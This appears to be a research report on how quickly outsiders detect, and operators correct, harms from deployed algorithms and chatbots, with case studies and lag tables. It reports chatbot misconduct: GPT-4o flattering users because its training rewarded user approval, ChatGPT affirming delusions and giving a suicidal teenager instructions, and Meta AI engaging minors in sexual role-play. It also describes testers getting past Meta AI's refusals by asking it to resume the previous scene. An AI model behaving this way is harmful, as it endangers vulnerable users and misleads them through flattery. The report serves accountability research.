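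Ofcom had sent the three companies its final notices in February, asking for six kinds of information, including how many posts they had removed or made less visible, how many users had seen harmful content, and how many British users had appealed against moderation decisions. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports that X called this the most burdensome request it had ever received from a regulator and said it would cost millions of pounds. The court did not accept that the demands were disproportionate.

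The companies also argued that Ofcom was using the wrong power. The Online Safety Act has separate rules requiring platforms to produce transparency reports, but these rules cover less information and could not take effect before June 2026. Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the court accepted the companies' principle that a public authority can't use a general power to get round the safeguards on a more specific one. But the judges held that the two powers serve different purposes, since transparency reports publish information while the notices collect it for Ofcom's own use.

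TikTok also argued that Ofcom had wanted an in-house database since at least late 2024 and had looked for a legal justification afterwards. The court found that Ofcom may well have wanted the information early on, but had kept an open mind and consulted before issuing the notices.

Ofcom is in a much stronger position than a researcher because it decides for itself what information it needs, and the most serious breaches of the Act can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Yet the ruling came about eight months after the notices, roughly as long as an Article 40(4) request takes if it goes through every stage. TikTok said it was considering the judgment, so the dispute may continue.

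The public may also learn little from the data. The court noted that Ofcom might not be allowed to publish what it receives, whereas vetted researchers in the EU must publish their results. Ofcom could use the data to find a harm and order a company to stop it without outsiders seeing the evidence. British researchers can't easily fill that gap. An expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that they still face significant barriers to obtaining social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

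## Harms found in deployed chatbots

A chatbot's answers usually go to one person, so researchers have no public page to copy and no file of decisions to request. Outsiders have still found harms, but the strength of their evidence varies. Testers can show that a chatbot gives harmful answers to their own prompts. Screenshots and transcripts can document harmful answers given to real users. Plaintiffs often allege that a chatbot's answers led someone to hurt themselves or another person, which is much harder to prove.

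### False election answers from Copilot

Microsoft released Bing Chat, which it later renamed Copilot, in February 2023. The chatbot combined OpenAI's GPT-4 model with Bing's search results. From 21 August to 2 October 2023, the non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked it questions that voters might ask before that October's elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. AlgorithmWatch's *ChatGPT and Co* reports that the testers used Swiss and German IP addresses, mostly did not log in, and gave the chatbot no personal history to adapt to.

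In *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* (Romano, Angius and colleagues, 2024), experts checked 1,374 of the 5,561 answers and found almost one in three false or nonsensical. On 12 September, for example, Copilot put a Bavarian party at 4% in the polls when that day's forecasts ranged from 12% to 17%. It never gave a correct list when asked for each party's top candidate in Hesse. It also invented scandals about candidates, sometimes citing news sources that had reported the facts correctly.

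The testers warned Microsoft before they published their first findings in October 2023. Microsoft said it had improved the chatbot and corrected some of the answers they had listed. A month later, the testers took another sample and found little change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Chatbot produces misinformation about elections*. Correcting individual answers was unlikely to help much, since voters can ask about an election in many other ways.

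The false answers began sometime between the February release and September, when the testers were recording them. Detection therefore took between a few weeks and eight months.

Microsoft made a broader correction after the European Commission got involved. The Commission asked Microsoft about the risks on 14 March 2024 and made the request legally binding on 17 May, which meant Microsoft could be fined for not answering (European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024)). That month Microsoft apparently added a separate software layer that blocked election questions, as Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) inferred in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* from the code of Copilot's web page.

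The new layer worked much better in some languages than in others. *(S)elected Moderation*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, found that Copilot blocked 90% of questions about the EU elections in English but only 28% in German. Many of the voters in the original study spoke German, so the correction largely missed them.

AlgorithmWatch tested Copilot again before three German state elections in September 2024. In August the chatbot blocked about 35% of the questions. AlgorithmWatch reported this to Microsoft, and the share rose to about 80%, eleven months after the first findings. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* estimates that 5% to 10% of the answers Copilot still gave contained clear errors. The share of all questions that led to a false answer was then roughly

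20% × 5% = 1%, up to 20% × 10% = 2%

compared with almost a third in 2023, although the questions were different. Blocking has a cost, because it also withholds correct answers. It was patchy too, and for some questions about parties or candidates Copilot blocked as few as 2%.

Tests like these measure how often a chatbot gets an answer wrong but not how many voters ask. Microsoft supplied some usage data on request. In the four days around each vote, it showed a few thousand queries that were probably about the election. At the 2024 error rate, 3,000 such queries would produce 30 to 60 false answers, compared with nearly 1,000 at the 2023 rate. Some users may only have wanted the results, and nobody knows whether a false answer changed anyone's vote.

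### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users posted examples of its flattery over the weekend. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT warmly encouraged a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (Live Science, 2025) describes another in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of a user for stopping their medication. Screenshots can be faked or lack context, but anyone who doubted these could test ChatGPT themselves.

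Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the problem on Sunday 27 April. That night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Detection took at most three days and correction about two more.

OpenAI had tested the update before release, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how those tests failed. OpenAI trains the model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes the ratings weakened the part of the score that had limited flattery.

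OpenAI then tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, suggested that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison but becomes irritating when every answer flatters. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression, and it trusted the trial users instead.

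The quick correction was also incomplete. Altman had said that the last "couple of" updates were too flattering, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI restored one of them. The restored version, which OpenAI called more balanced, dated from late March and stayed the default until August. If its milder flattery counts as part of the harm, the correction lag was more than three months.

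### Meta's chatbots and children

Outsiders had both test results and leaked rules for Meta's chatbots. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal learned that Meta's staff were worried about how the chatbots talked to minors. Its reporters began testing them in January and held hundreds of conversations, some from Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The newspaper published *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) on 26 April.

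The reporters found that Meta AI, the company's main chatbot, and many user-created chatbots would take part in sexual role-play even after a tester had given their age and school grade. Meta AI often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

Meta called the tests manipulative and said this use of its product was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It still made changes after the Journal shared its findings and before the article appeared. Accounts registered to teenagers got a version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing. But in the days before publication, Meta AI often allowed romantic role-play with users who said they were underage. A user-made chatbot posing as a submissive schoolgirl was still available two months after the Journal sent Meta transcripts of its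 conversations.

On 14 August 2025 Jeff Horwitz, who had written the Journal article, reported for Reuters that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (quoted in Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). Meta told Semafor that it had removed "erroneous" notes from the document and that its policies prohibited sexualising children (*Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*).

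The tests came 110 days before the leak and showed what the chatbots did, but Meta could still argue that the reporters had forced the behaviour. The guidelines weaken this defence for romantic conversations, which Meta had permitted in writing. They don't show whether the reporters forced the graphic scenes, which probably broke Meta's rules, since an employee had warned in an internal note that Meta AI would violate its rules "within a few prompts".

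The guidelines also covered problems that the Journal had not been testing for, allowing chatbots to produce false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The guidelines don't prove that any user received such answers, so a tester would have to check.

The Journal learned what to test from insiders, so the two methods were not independent. Insiders also told it that Mark Zuckerberg had resisted limits on teenagers' access, which Meta denied. Internal documents that became public in a New Mexico lawsuit nine months later supported the insiders' account. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

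Meta loosened its chatbots' limits after a hacker conference in August 2023, where its chatbot proved harder to provoke than its rivals but also duller. The harm began between then and January 2025, so detection took between three and 20 months. Nobody has published a count of the children who had such conversations. In November 2025, New Mexico won a ruling that Meta's chatbot records belonged in its case, although Meta had objected that producing them in time was "entirely infeasible" (Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025)).

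### Grok's images on X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X and replies to users there. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results in public replies, and the women in the pictures could recognise themselves.

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January 2026 and restricted it further on 14 January. The public therefore noticed the harm within about two weeks of its start, and X made its first correction almost as quickly.

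The counts came later, on 22 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that X had sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X between 29 December and 9 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports its estimate that 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children. Each sampled image stood for 230 posted ones, so the estimate for children rests on about 101 images. If the group classified them correctly, the 95% margin of error is

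- 1.96 × √101 ≈ 20 images in the sample
- 20 × 230 = 4,600 images on X

The number of sexualised images of children was therefore probably between about 19,000 and 28,000. The figure of 3 million depends far less on chance than on the definition of "sexualised", which the group applied with the help of AI. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a more cautious figure of at least 1.8 million, which covers only women.

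Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests and could not tell who had consented. Some of the 3 million images may show invented people or users who asked for pictures of themselves. But Grok made the images for real users, so X could not dismiss them as the product of an artificial test.

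### Suicides and delusions

The most serious allegations against chatbots concern long private conversations. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked his staff to investigate. The emails first alerted OpenAI to the problem, but because they were private, this report doesn't use them to set the detection date.

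OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of suicide risk or psychological distress.

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide that same March and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and, in its last messages, gave him practical instructions. The public learned of this when his parents sued OpenAI in August, four months after his death. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

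Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reporting for the New York Times, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT had told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and had told a recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered a formula that would break the internet.

Such a list can't show that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide or psychosis. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, a group as large as ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would suffer

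800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000

suicides a year even if the chatbot had no effect at all. People in crisis may also turn to a chatbot because they are already ill.

Transcripts are much stronger evidence than a count of deaths. Adam Raine's chat transcripts show how ChatGPT responded to a suicidal teenager, and a court doesn't need statistics to decide whether the company should have prevented those responses. It remains an allegation that he would have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently.

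People inside and outside OpenAI had seen the general danger years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how its language model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In October 2023, in its first article on Copilot, AlgorithmWatch mentioned a Belgian man's suicide that reports had linked to a chatbot based on another organisation's model. Neither date counts as the detection date for ChatGPT, because it didn't exist in 2020 and the Belgian man had used a different chatbot.

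In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less likely to agree with delusions. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better. The company also began searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many messages. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

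Some users also resisted the correction because they found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October OpenAI's head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and the company soon let customers choose a friendlier personality. Outsiders would have to run long test conversations with every new setting to find out whether the harm had returned.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

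On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot and killed eight people, injured about 25 others, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, after its automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

About a dozen OpenAI employees had discussed whether to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT conversations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*. The company decided that the conversations did not indicate an imminent and credible risk, its threshold for a referral. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, points out that the suspect kept using ChatGPT through other accounts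 after the ban. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting, and it did not mention the flagged conversations when it met provincial officials the day after the attack.

The press reported the ban about ten days after the shooting, which is a short detection lag. The important interval in this case is the eight months between when OpenAI's staff saw a warning and when anyone was hurt. Outsiders had no way of seeing that warning. In the other cases, someone at the company learned of a harm that was already happening.

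*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI later said it had changed its approach and would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it now. This doesn't establish that its old threshold for referring accounts was unreasonable at the time. Suppose a company flags 1,000 accounts a year for violent scenarios and one of their owners goes on to attack somebody. If it reported all of them, the police would receive 999 reports about people who attacked nobody, including novelists and angry teenagers. To judge OpenAI's threshold, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts it had flagged and what this user had written.

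The victims' families and the province have gone to court to find out more. By September 2026 there were 37 claims against OpenAI over the shooting, 30 of them new that month (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, accusing it of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then sued in California. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The claims that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and that OpenAI could have prevented it are so far only allegations.

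### Public outputs and private conversations

| Case | Evidence | Onset | Detection | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's election answers | Tests | February to September 2023 | October 2023 | May to September 2024, partial |
| GPT-4o's April update | Real use | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | 27–29 April 2025 |
| Meta's chatbots and minors | Tests and leaked rules | August 2023 to January 2025 | 26 April 2025 | By 26 April 2025, partial |
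| Grok's images on X | Real use | Late December 2025 | By 9 January 2026 | 8–14 January 2026, on X |
| Adam Raine's conversations | Real use; cause of death alleged in court | March 2025 | August 2025 | August to October 2025, partial |
| Tumbler Ridge | Alleged in court | 10 February 2026 | About 20 February 2026 | New approach to referrals after the shooting |

Outsiders could count only Grok's images among the harmful outputs described here, because Grok posted them publicly. Reporters found about 50 mental health crises involving ChatGPT one by one, but only OpenAI could estimate how many of its users showed signs of psychosis or mania.

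However, users exposed the flattery in a GPT-4o update within days, even though it happened in private conversations. Almost everyone who used the update met the same behaviour. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and one affected user in 100,000 posts about a fault. If the fault affects everyone, 5,000 people post about it. If it affects one user in 10,000, then 50,000 people experience it and the expected number of posts is 0.5. People with a delusion are probably even less likely to report it, since they don't think anything is wrong.

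Copilot's errors were also easy to study, because a tester could ask a voter's question and get the kind of answer a voter would get. Such testing works less well for a conversation like Adam Raine's, which developed over weeks and depended on what he had already written. His parents could describe it only because they had the messages. In Tumbler Ridge, the province was still asking for the messages seven months after the shooting.

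Six cases are too few to separate the effect of privacy from that of their other differences, especially as only one involved mainly public output. Even in that case, the CCDH's figure of 3 million left out any images that users made in the separate Grok app and kept private, because the CCDH sampled only images posted on X. Engadget reported that the app could still undress people in photographs after X restricted the feature on its own site.

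## How the methods compare on speed and on what they found

Eighteen of the harms described so far have a detection date and at least one other date. The table groups them by the route that first exposed them. A question mark means a date is uncertain, usually because the table uses the system's launch date in place of the date the harm began. A dash means no date is available.

| System | Harm | Route of first detection | Onset | Detection | Correction | Detection lag | Correction lag |
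|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advert filters | Advertisers could exclude people by race | Test adverts | Nov 2014? | Oct 2016 | Sept 2019? | Up to 2 years | About 35 months |
| Facebook advert delivery | Housing adverts skewed by race | Test adverts | — | Apr 2019 | Jan 2023, US only | — | 45 months |
| Face analysis (three vendors) | More errors for darker-skinned women | Test photographs | By spring 2017? | Feb 2018 | Feb–June 2018 | 9 months or more | 2 weeks to 4½ months |
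| Copilot | False election answers | Test questions | Feb–Sept 2023? | Oct 2023 | May–Sept 2024, partial | Weeks to 8 months | 7–11 months |
| Meta's chatbots | Sexual role-play with minors | Test accounts, after tips from staff | Aug 2023–Jan 2025? | Apr 2025 | By Apr 2025, partial | 3–20 months | Zero or negative |
| Facebook groups | Political groups recommended despite a promise | Data donation | Oct–Dec 2020? | Jan 2021 | Jan 2021, did not last | 7 weeks to 3½ months | 6 days |
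| Facebook political adverts | Missing labels | Data donation | 8 Oct 2020 | Late Oct 2020 | — | About 2 weeks | — |
| Amazon search | Own brands placed first | News report, later scraping | 2007 or later? | June 2020 | — | Up to 13 years | — |
| COMPAS in Broward County | More false alarms for Black defendants | Public records | 2010–2013? | May 2016 | — | 3 to 6 years or more | — |
| Health-cost algorithm | Sicker Black patients passed over | Customer's data | 2013 or earlier? | Oct 2019 | — | Almost 6 years or more | — |
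| Epic sepsis model | Missed two-thirds of cases | Customer's data | 2018? | June 2021 | Nov 2022, partial | About 3 years | 17 months |
| Robodebt | Wrong debts | Complaints | Early 2015 | Dec 2016 | Nov 2019 | Just under 2 years | 35 months |
| Dutch childcare benefits (Eindhoven) | Disproportionate recoveries | Complaints | Late 2014 | Aug 2017 | Oct 2019 | About 33 months | 26 months |
| MiDAS | False findings of fraud | Complaints and local news | Oct 2013 | Spring 2015? | Aug 2015? | About 18 months | About 4 months |
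| ChatGPT (Adam Raine) | Harmful replies to a suicidal teenager | Lawsuit | Mar 2025 | Aug 2025 | Aug–Oct 2025, partial | About 5 months | Up to 2 months |
| Facebook's angry-face weight | Wider spread of misinformation | Leaked documents | Jan 2018? | Oct 2021 | Sept 2020 | About 45 months | −13 months |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o update) | Flattery | Users' posts | 24–25 Apr 2025 | By 27 Apr 2025 | 27–29 Apr 2025, partial | Up to 3 days | About 2 days |
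| Grok on X | Sexualised images of real people | Users' posts | Late Dec 2025 | By 9 Jan 2026 | 8–14 Jan 2026, on X | About 2 weeks | Under a week |

The 18 cases were selected because they are well documented, and six of them involve Facebook or its parent company, Meta. The table leaves out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where ChatGPT's role is still only alleged, and TikTok's feeds of depressing content, for which we have only a detection date.

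Users' posts were the fastest method, because the fault appeared on people's screens and nobody had to design a study. In the two data donation cases, detection took between two weeks and three and a half months. Both came from projects already collecting data around the 2020 US election, when researchers were looking for this kind of fault.

Detecting a harm through a controlled test took from a few weeks to two years, and most of that time passed before the test began. Facebook approved ProPublica's discriminatory advert in 15 minutes, but the racial filters may have been available for two years before a reporter tried one.

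Public records and customers' data have the longest lags, at about three years or more. Scraping was not the first method to reveal the harm in any row of the table. The Markup's scrape of Amazon measured a practice that ProPublica had reported 16 months earlier.

Complaints exposed the harms in the three benefits systems after 18 to 33 months. The only leak in the table came after about 45 months, and Facebook had fixed the problem by then. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act has no row because researchers have not yet detected a harm through it.

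The routes find different harms, so this comparison is not a ranking. A panel of Facebook users could not have tested a hospital's predictions, and Grok's posts were visible without a leak.

The four longest correction lags run from 26 to 45 months, and in all four a court case helped bring the correction. This doesn't prove that lawsuits are a slow remedy, because operators that fix their software quickly never reach a judgment or settlement. With Robodebt and Facebook's racial filters, the harm lasted longer after the public learned of it than before.

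### Why these lags have no meaningful average

Only seven of the 18 cases have a firm date for when the harm began, so an average detection time would depend heavily on guesses about the other 11. Even with better dates, the average would leave out harms that nobody has found.

Audits that find nothing are also mostly missing, since a newspaper has little reason to run a story about a system that passed. The study of YouTube's recommendations with counterfactual bots, which found less partisan viewing on average, is an exception. Without the other audits that found nothing, nobody can tell whether a method finds a harm in one attempt out of two or one out of 50. Those audits would also help show when a harm began. If an audit had found no skew in a system in 2022 and another found a large one in 2025, the harm probably began in between.

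Crediting each case to one route is also a simplification. The tests of Meta's chatbots began with tips from staff, and it took tribunal rulings, press reports and two lawsuits to end Robodebt.

The last problem is truncation. A system that has been in use for two years can't yet have a harm that took four years to detect. Suppose that every harm begins at deployment, that half of all harms surface after six months and that the other half surface after four years. The true average lag is

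(6 + 48) ÷ 2 = 27 months

Now compare 100 harms in systems deployed five years ago with 100 in systems deployed two years ago:

| Systems deployed | Harms that exist | Harms found so far | Average lag of those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years ago | 100 | 100 | 27 months |
| Two years ago | 100 | 50 | 6 months |

The newer systems do not have half as many harms as the older ones, and outsiders do not find those harms more than four times as fast, though both appear to be true.

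Growth makes the distortion worse. If the number of new harms doubles every year, recent harms outnumber old ones, and only the quick half of the recent ones have surfaced. For each slow harm found so far, there are 2^3.5, or about 11.3, quick ones. The average lag across everything found is then

(11.3 × 6 + 1 × 48) ÷ 12.3 ≈ 9.4 months

which is about a third of the true figure, even though the dataset includes old systems too.

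Analysts can compare groups more fairly by counting only the harms found within the same time after deployment. With a two-year limit, both groups in the example have 50 harms and an average lag of six months, so the false improvement disappears. The slow harms are still missing, but from both groups equally.

This caution applies to the chatbot cases in the table. None of those harms could have begun before February 2023, so by December 2026 none could have a lag longer than 46 months. The health algorithm's harm took six years, or nearly six, to surface. A harm that began with Copilot's launch and took six years would not come to light until 2029.

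Data cleaning can also remove slow harms. Abraham and colleagues treated reporting lags that were negative or longer than five years as invalid, and typically dropped 8% to 13% of records as a result. The five-year limit is a sensible guard against mistyped dates, but it would also remove the health algorithm from the table.

The deepfake data may also exaggerate how much faster detection has become. Incidents from before 2019 often had lags of several years, while those after 2021 had a median lag of one day. People probably notice fakes faster now that they know to look for them. But the data ended in September 2025, so the longest possible recorded lag for a fake made in early 2023 is two years and nine months.

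### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues offer a broader view of what happens between a discovery and a correction. For each of their 40 campaigns, they built a timeline from public material such as news articles, court documents and social media posts. They sorted the events into six phases:

1. Discovery: the public learns that the system exists, or that it does or could do harm.
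2. Diagnosis: critics gather more evidence, for example through an audit or a records request.
3. Dissemination: they bring the evidence to a wider audience.
4. Dialogue: the operator answers its critics, sometimes by denying the problem.
5. Decision: the operator or an authority repairs the system, abandons it or leaves it alone.
6. Death: the operator phases out an abandoned system, and people seek redress for past decisions.

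The phases can repeat or overlap, and some campaigns skip one. An operator may try to repair the system, face more criticism and later abandon it.

The campaign against Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, went through most of the phases in a week. In May 2023 news broke that the association had dismissed its helpline staff and would direct people to Tessa. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice, such as counting calories, that could trigger an eating disorder. An executive accused her of lying and then withdrew the accusation. Two days after her post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

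Tessa had been available for 15 months by then. It may have started giving harmful advice at any point in that period, and the dismissals probably gave people a reason to test it.

The process was much slower in Pittsburgh. The city began a predictive-policing pilot in February 2017 without telling residents. They couldn't learn of it, or object, until the researchers involved published a paper 20 months later, in October 2018. Students then requested records and organised a petition. The city said in June 2020 that the pilot had ended, and the council banned predictive policing that September.

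In a third timeline, the lag depends heavily on how detection is defined. Jordan launched Takaful, a programme that uses an algorithm to allocate cash assistance, in May 2019. Johnson's team dates the discovery of harm to October 2021, when Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents, which gives a lag of 29 months. The definition used here dates detection to June 2023, when the organisation published its findings, so the lag is 49 months. Takaful was still in use when Johnson's study appeared in 2024.

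Across the 40 cases, consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Organisations responded faster when criticism spread widely. Oregon decided to stop using a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, although the tool had been in a pilot for four years. Court cases took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement.

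Stand-alone products were also easier to abandon. An association can switch off a chatbot in an afternoon, but when courts struck down algorithms that allocated care, officials had to find another way to allocate it.

Johnson's team drew these observations from comparing timelines and did not test them statistically. The team also chose cases that had enough public documentation and in which somebody had called for the system to be abandoned, so harms that companies quietly fixed are largely absent. Even so, the pattern is close to the one in the table, and 16 of the 40 cases came from outside the United States.

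### What incident databases add

Incident databases contain thousands of cases, but they don't necessarily solve the problem of a small, selected sample. In the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, the median known gap between onset and listing was 117 days. At least nine of the 18 cases in the table took longer than that to detect.

The two figures probably differ more because they cover different kinds of harm than because either is inaccurate. MIT classifies the entries in the AI Incident Database and finds that around half now involve systems that generate images, video or voices. A fake video of a politician can be news the next day, so detection will seem faster in a database that contains more fakes.

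The dates also affect findings unrelated to speed. Allmendinger's team wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before it caused harm, so they matched 1,901 of the incidents to companies' filings with the SEC, the US financial regulator. When they used the listed dates throughout, 106 incidents with no prior warning appeared to have one, because the company had filed the warning after the harm began but before the listed date. That is about a tenth of the matched incidents with known start dates.

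The main result hardly changed. For half of the matched incidents, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. The researchers think this is because companies warn investors about harms that could cost them money, and nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate.

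The same study found that companies reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their SEC filings. It did not count admissions made elsewhere, such as on a company blog. OpenAI, for example, published a quite detailed account of the flattering GPT-4o update but has no SEC filings in the dataset, although it is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The 1.7% therefore measures what companies tell investors and isn't comparable with the 5% that Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz attributed to internal monitoring.

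### A check against compulsory reports

California requires self-driving car collisions to be reported within ten days, which provides a rare way to test how well news-based databases track events. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while reported collisions reached 22 a month.

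They used the same rules to sort each month into one of six phases, first from the database and then from the official reports. The phases ranged from no evidence of incidents to a persistently high rate. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that equals 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match:

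κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Reporting delay can't explain this. The correlation was never statistically significant, even when the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction.

The main reason is that the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months the paper counts, although the paper's dates span only 74 months. The official record had at least one collision in every month, according to the paper, so the two could not have agreed in those 46 months. Even in the other 39 months, they agreed only a third of the time (13 months).

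News coverage can mislead about whether harms are rising or falling. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its self-driving cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the average number of incidents in the database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The authors attribute this to heavier media coverage, though the rise was not statistically significant.

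The comparison is a little unfair because the database also includes incidents in other places and with Tesla's driver-assistance features, while the official reports cover only autonomous testing in California and include minor bumps. Still, someone with only the database could not have told from the counts whether the roads were becoming safer. Abraham's team thinks experts can do better by reading the individual reports, and used those reports to identify when Cruise entered and left the California market.

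The general problem is that a count combines several quantities. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate them in a way that amounts to

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If use of a product triples, harms per use fall by half, and the share of harms recorded doubles, the number of recorded harms will triple even though the product has become safer to use.

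Entries also vary widely in how many people they represent. Mengesha's team searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2025 entries represented 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because a few described many people at once, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. Neither the rise from two entries to 12 nor the rise from two cases to at least 10,000 is a good estimate of how much the harm grew.

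Mengesha and colleagues add that databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse ones. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for public evidence of AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, raises a similar concern that databases under-represent technical incidents in which nobody dies. It also warns that a report can take months to enter a database.

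### Failures that set off no alarm

The databases mostly record when the public learned of a problem. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, asks whether the operator's own monitoring would have caught it. She calls a failure silent if it is discovered only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, weeks to months later. Of the 36 public incidents she could verify, 53% were silent.

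The sample is small. With 19 silent incidents out of 36, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 36) ≈ 0.16

so the share could be anywhere from about 37% to 69%, even if the incidents were a random sample. They were not, because they came from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and companies' published accounts of their failures. Bajaj also reports 52% for a larger set of 50, but the other 14 are composites she constructed. In addition, her scheme treats one class of failure as silent by definition, so part of the result follows from how she sorted the incidents.

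The finding is still plausible. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, even though engineers were watching those services for faults. Monitoring tends to catch crashes and slow responses, but it can miss wrong answers that arrive promptly and look correct.

A failure that the operator doesn't notice may be obvious to someone else. In one of Bajaj's examples, an Air Canada chatbot told a bereaved passenger he could claim a discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Nothing alerted Air Canada to the error, but the passenger discovered it when he tried to claim the money.

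### What makes a harm quick to find

The clearest divide in the table is between harms that a single output can prove and harms that can be proved only with totals across many outputs. One approved advert proved that Facebook allowed landlords to exclude people by race, and one reply can prove that a chatbot sends sexual messages to a child. A single output could prove the harm in eight of the 18 cases, and outsiders detected all eight within two years.

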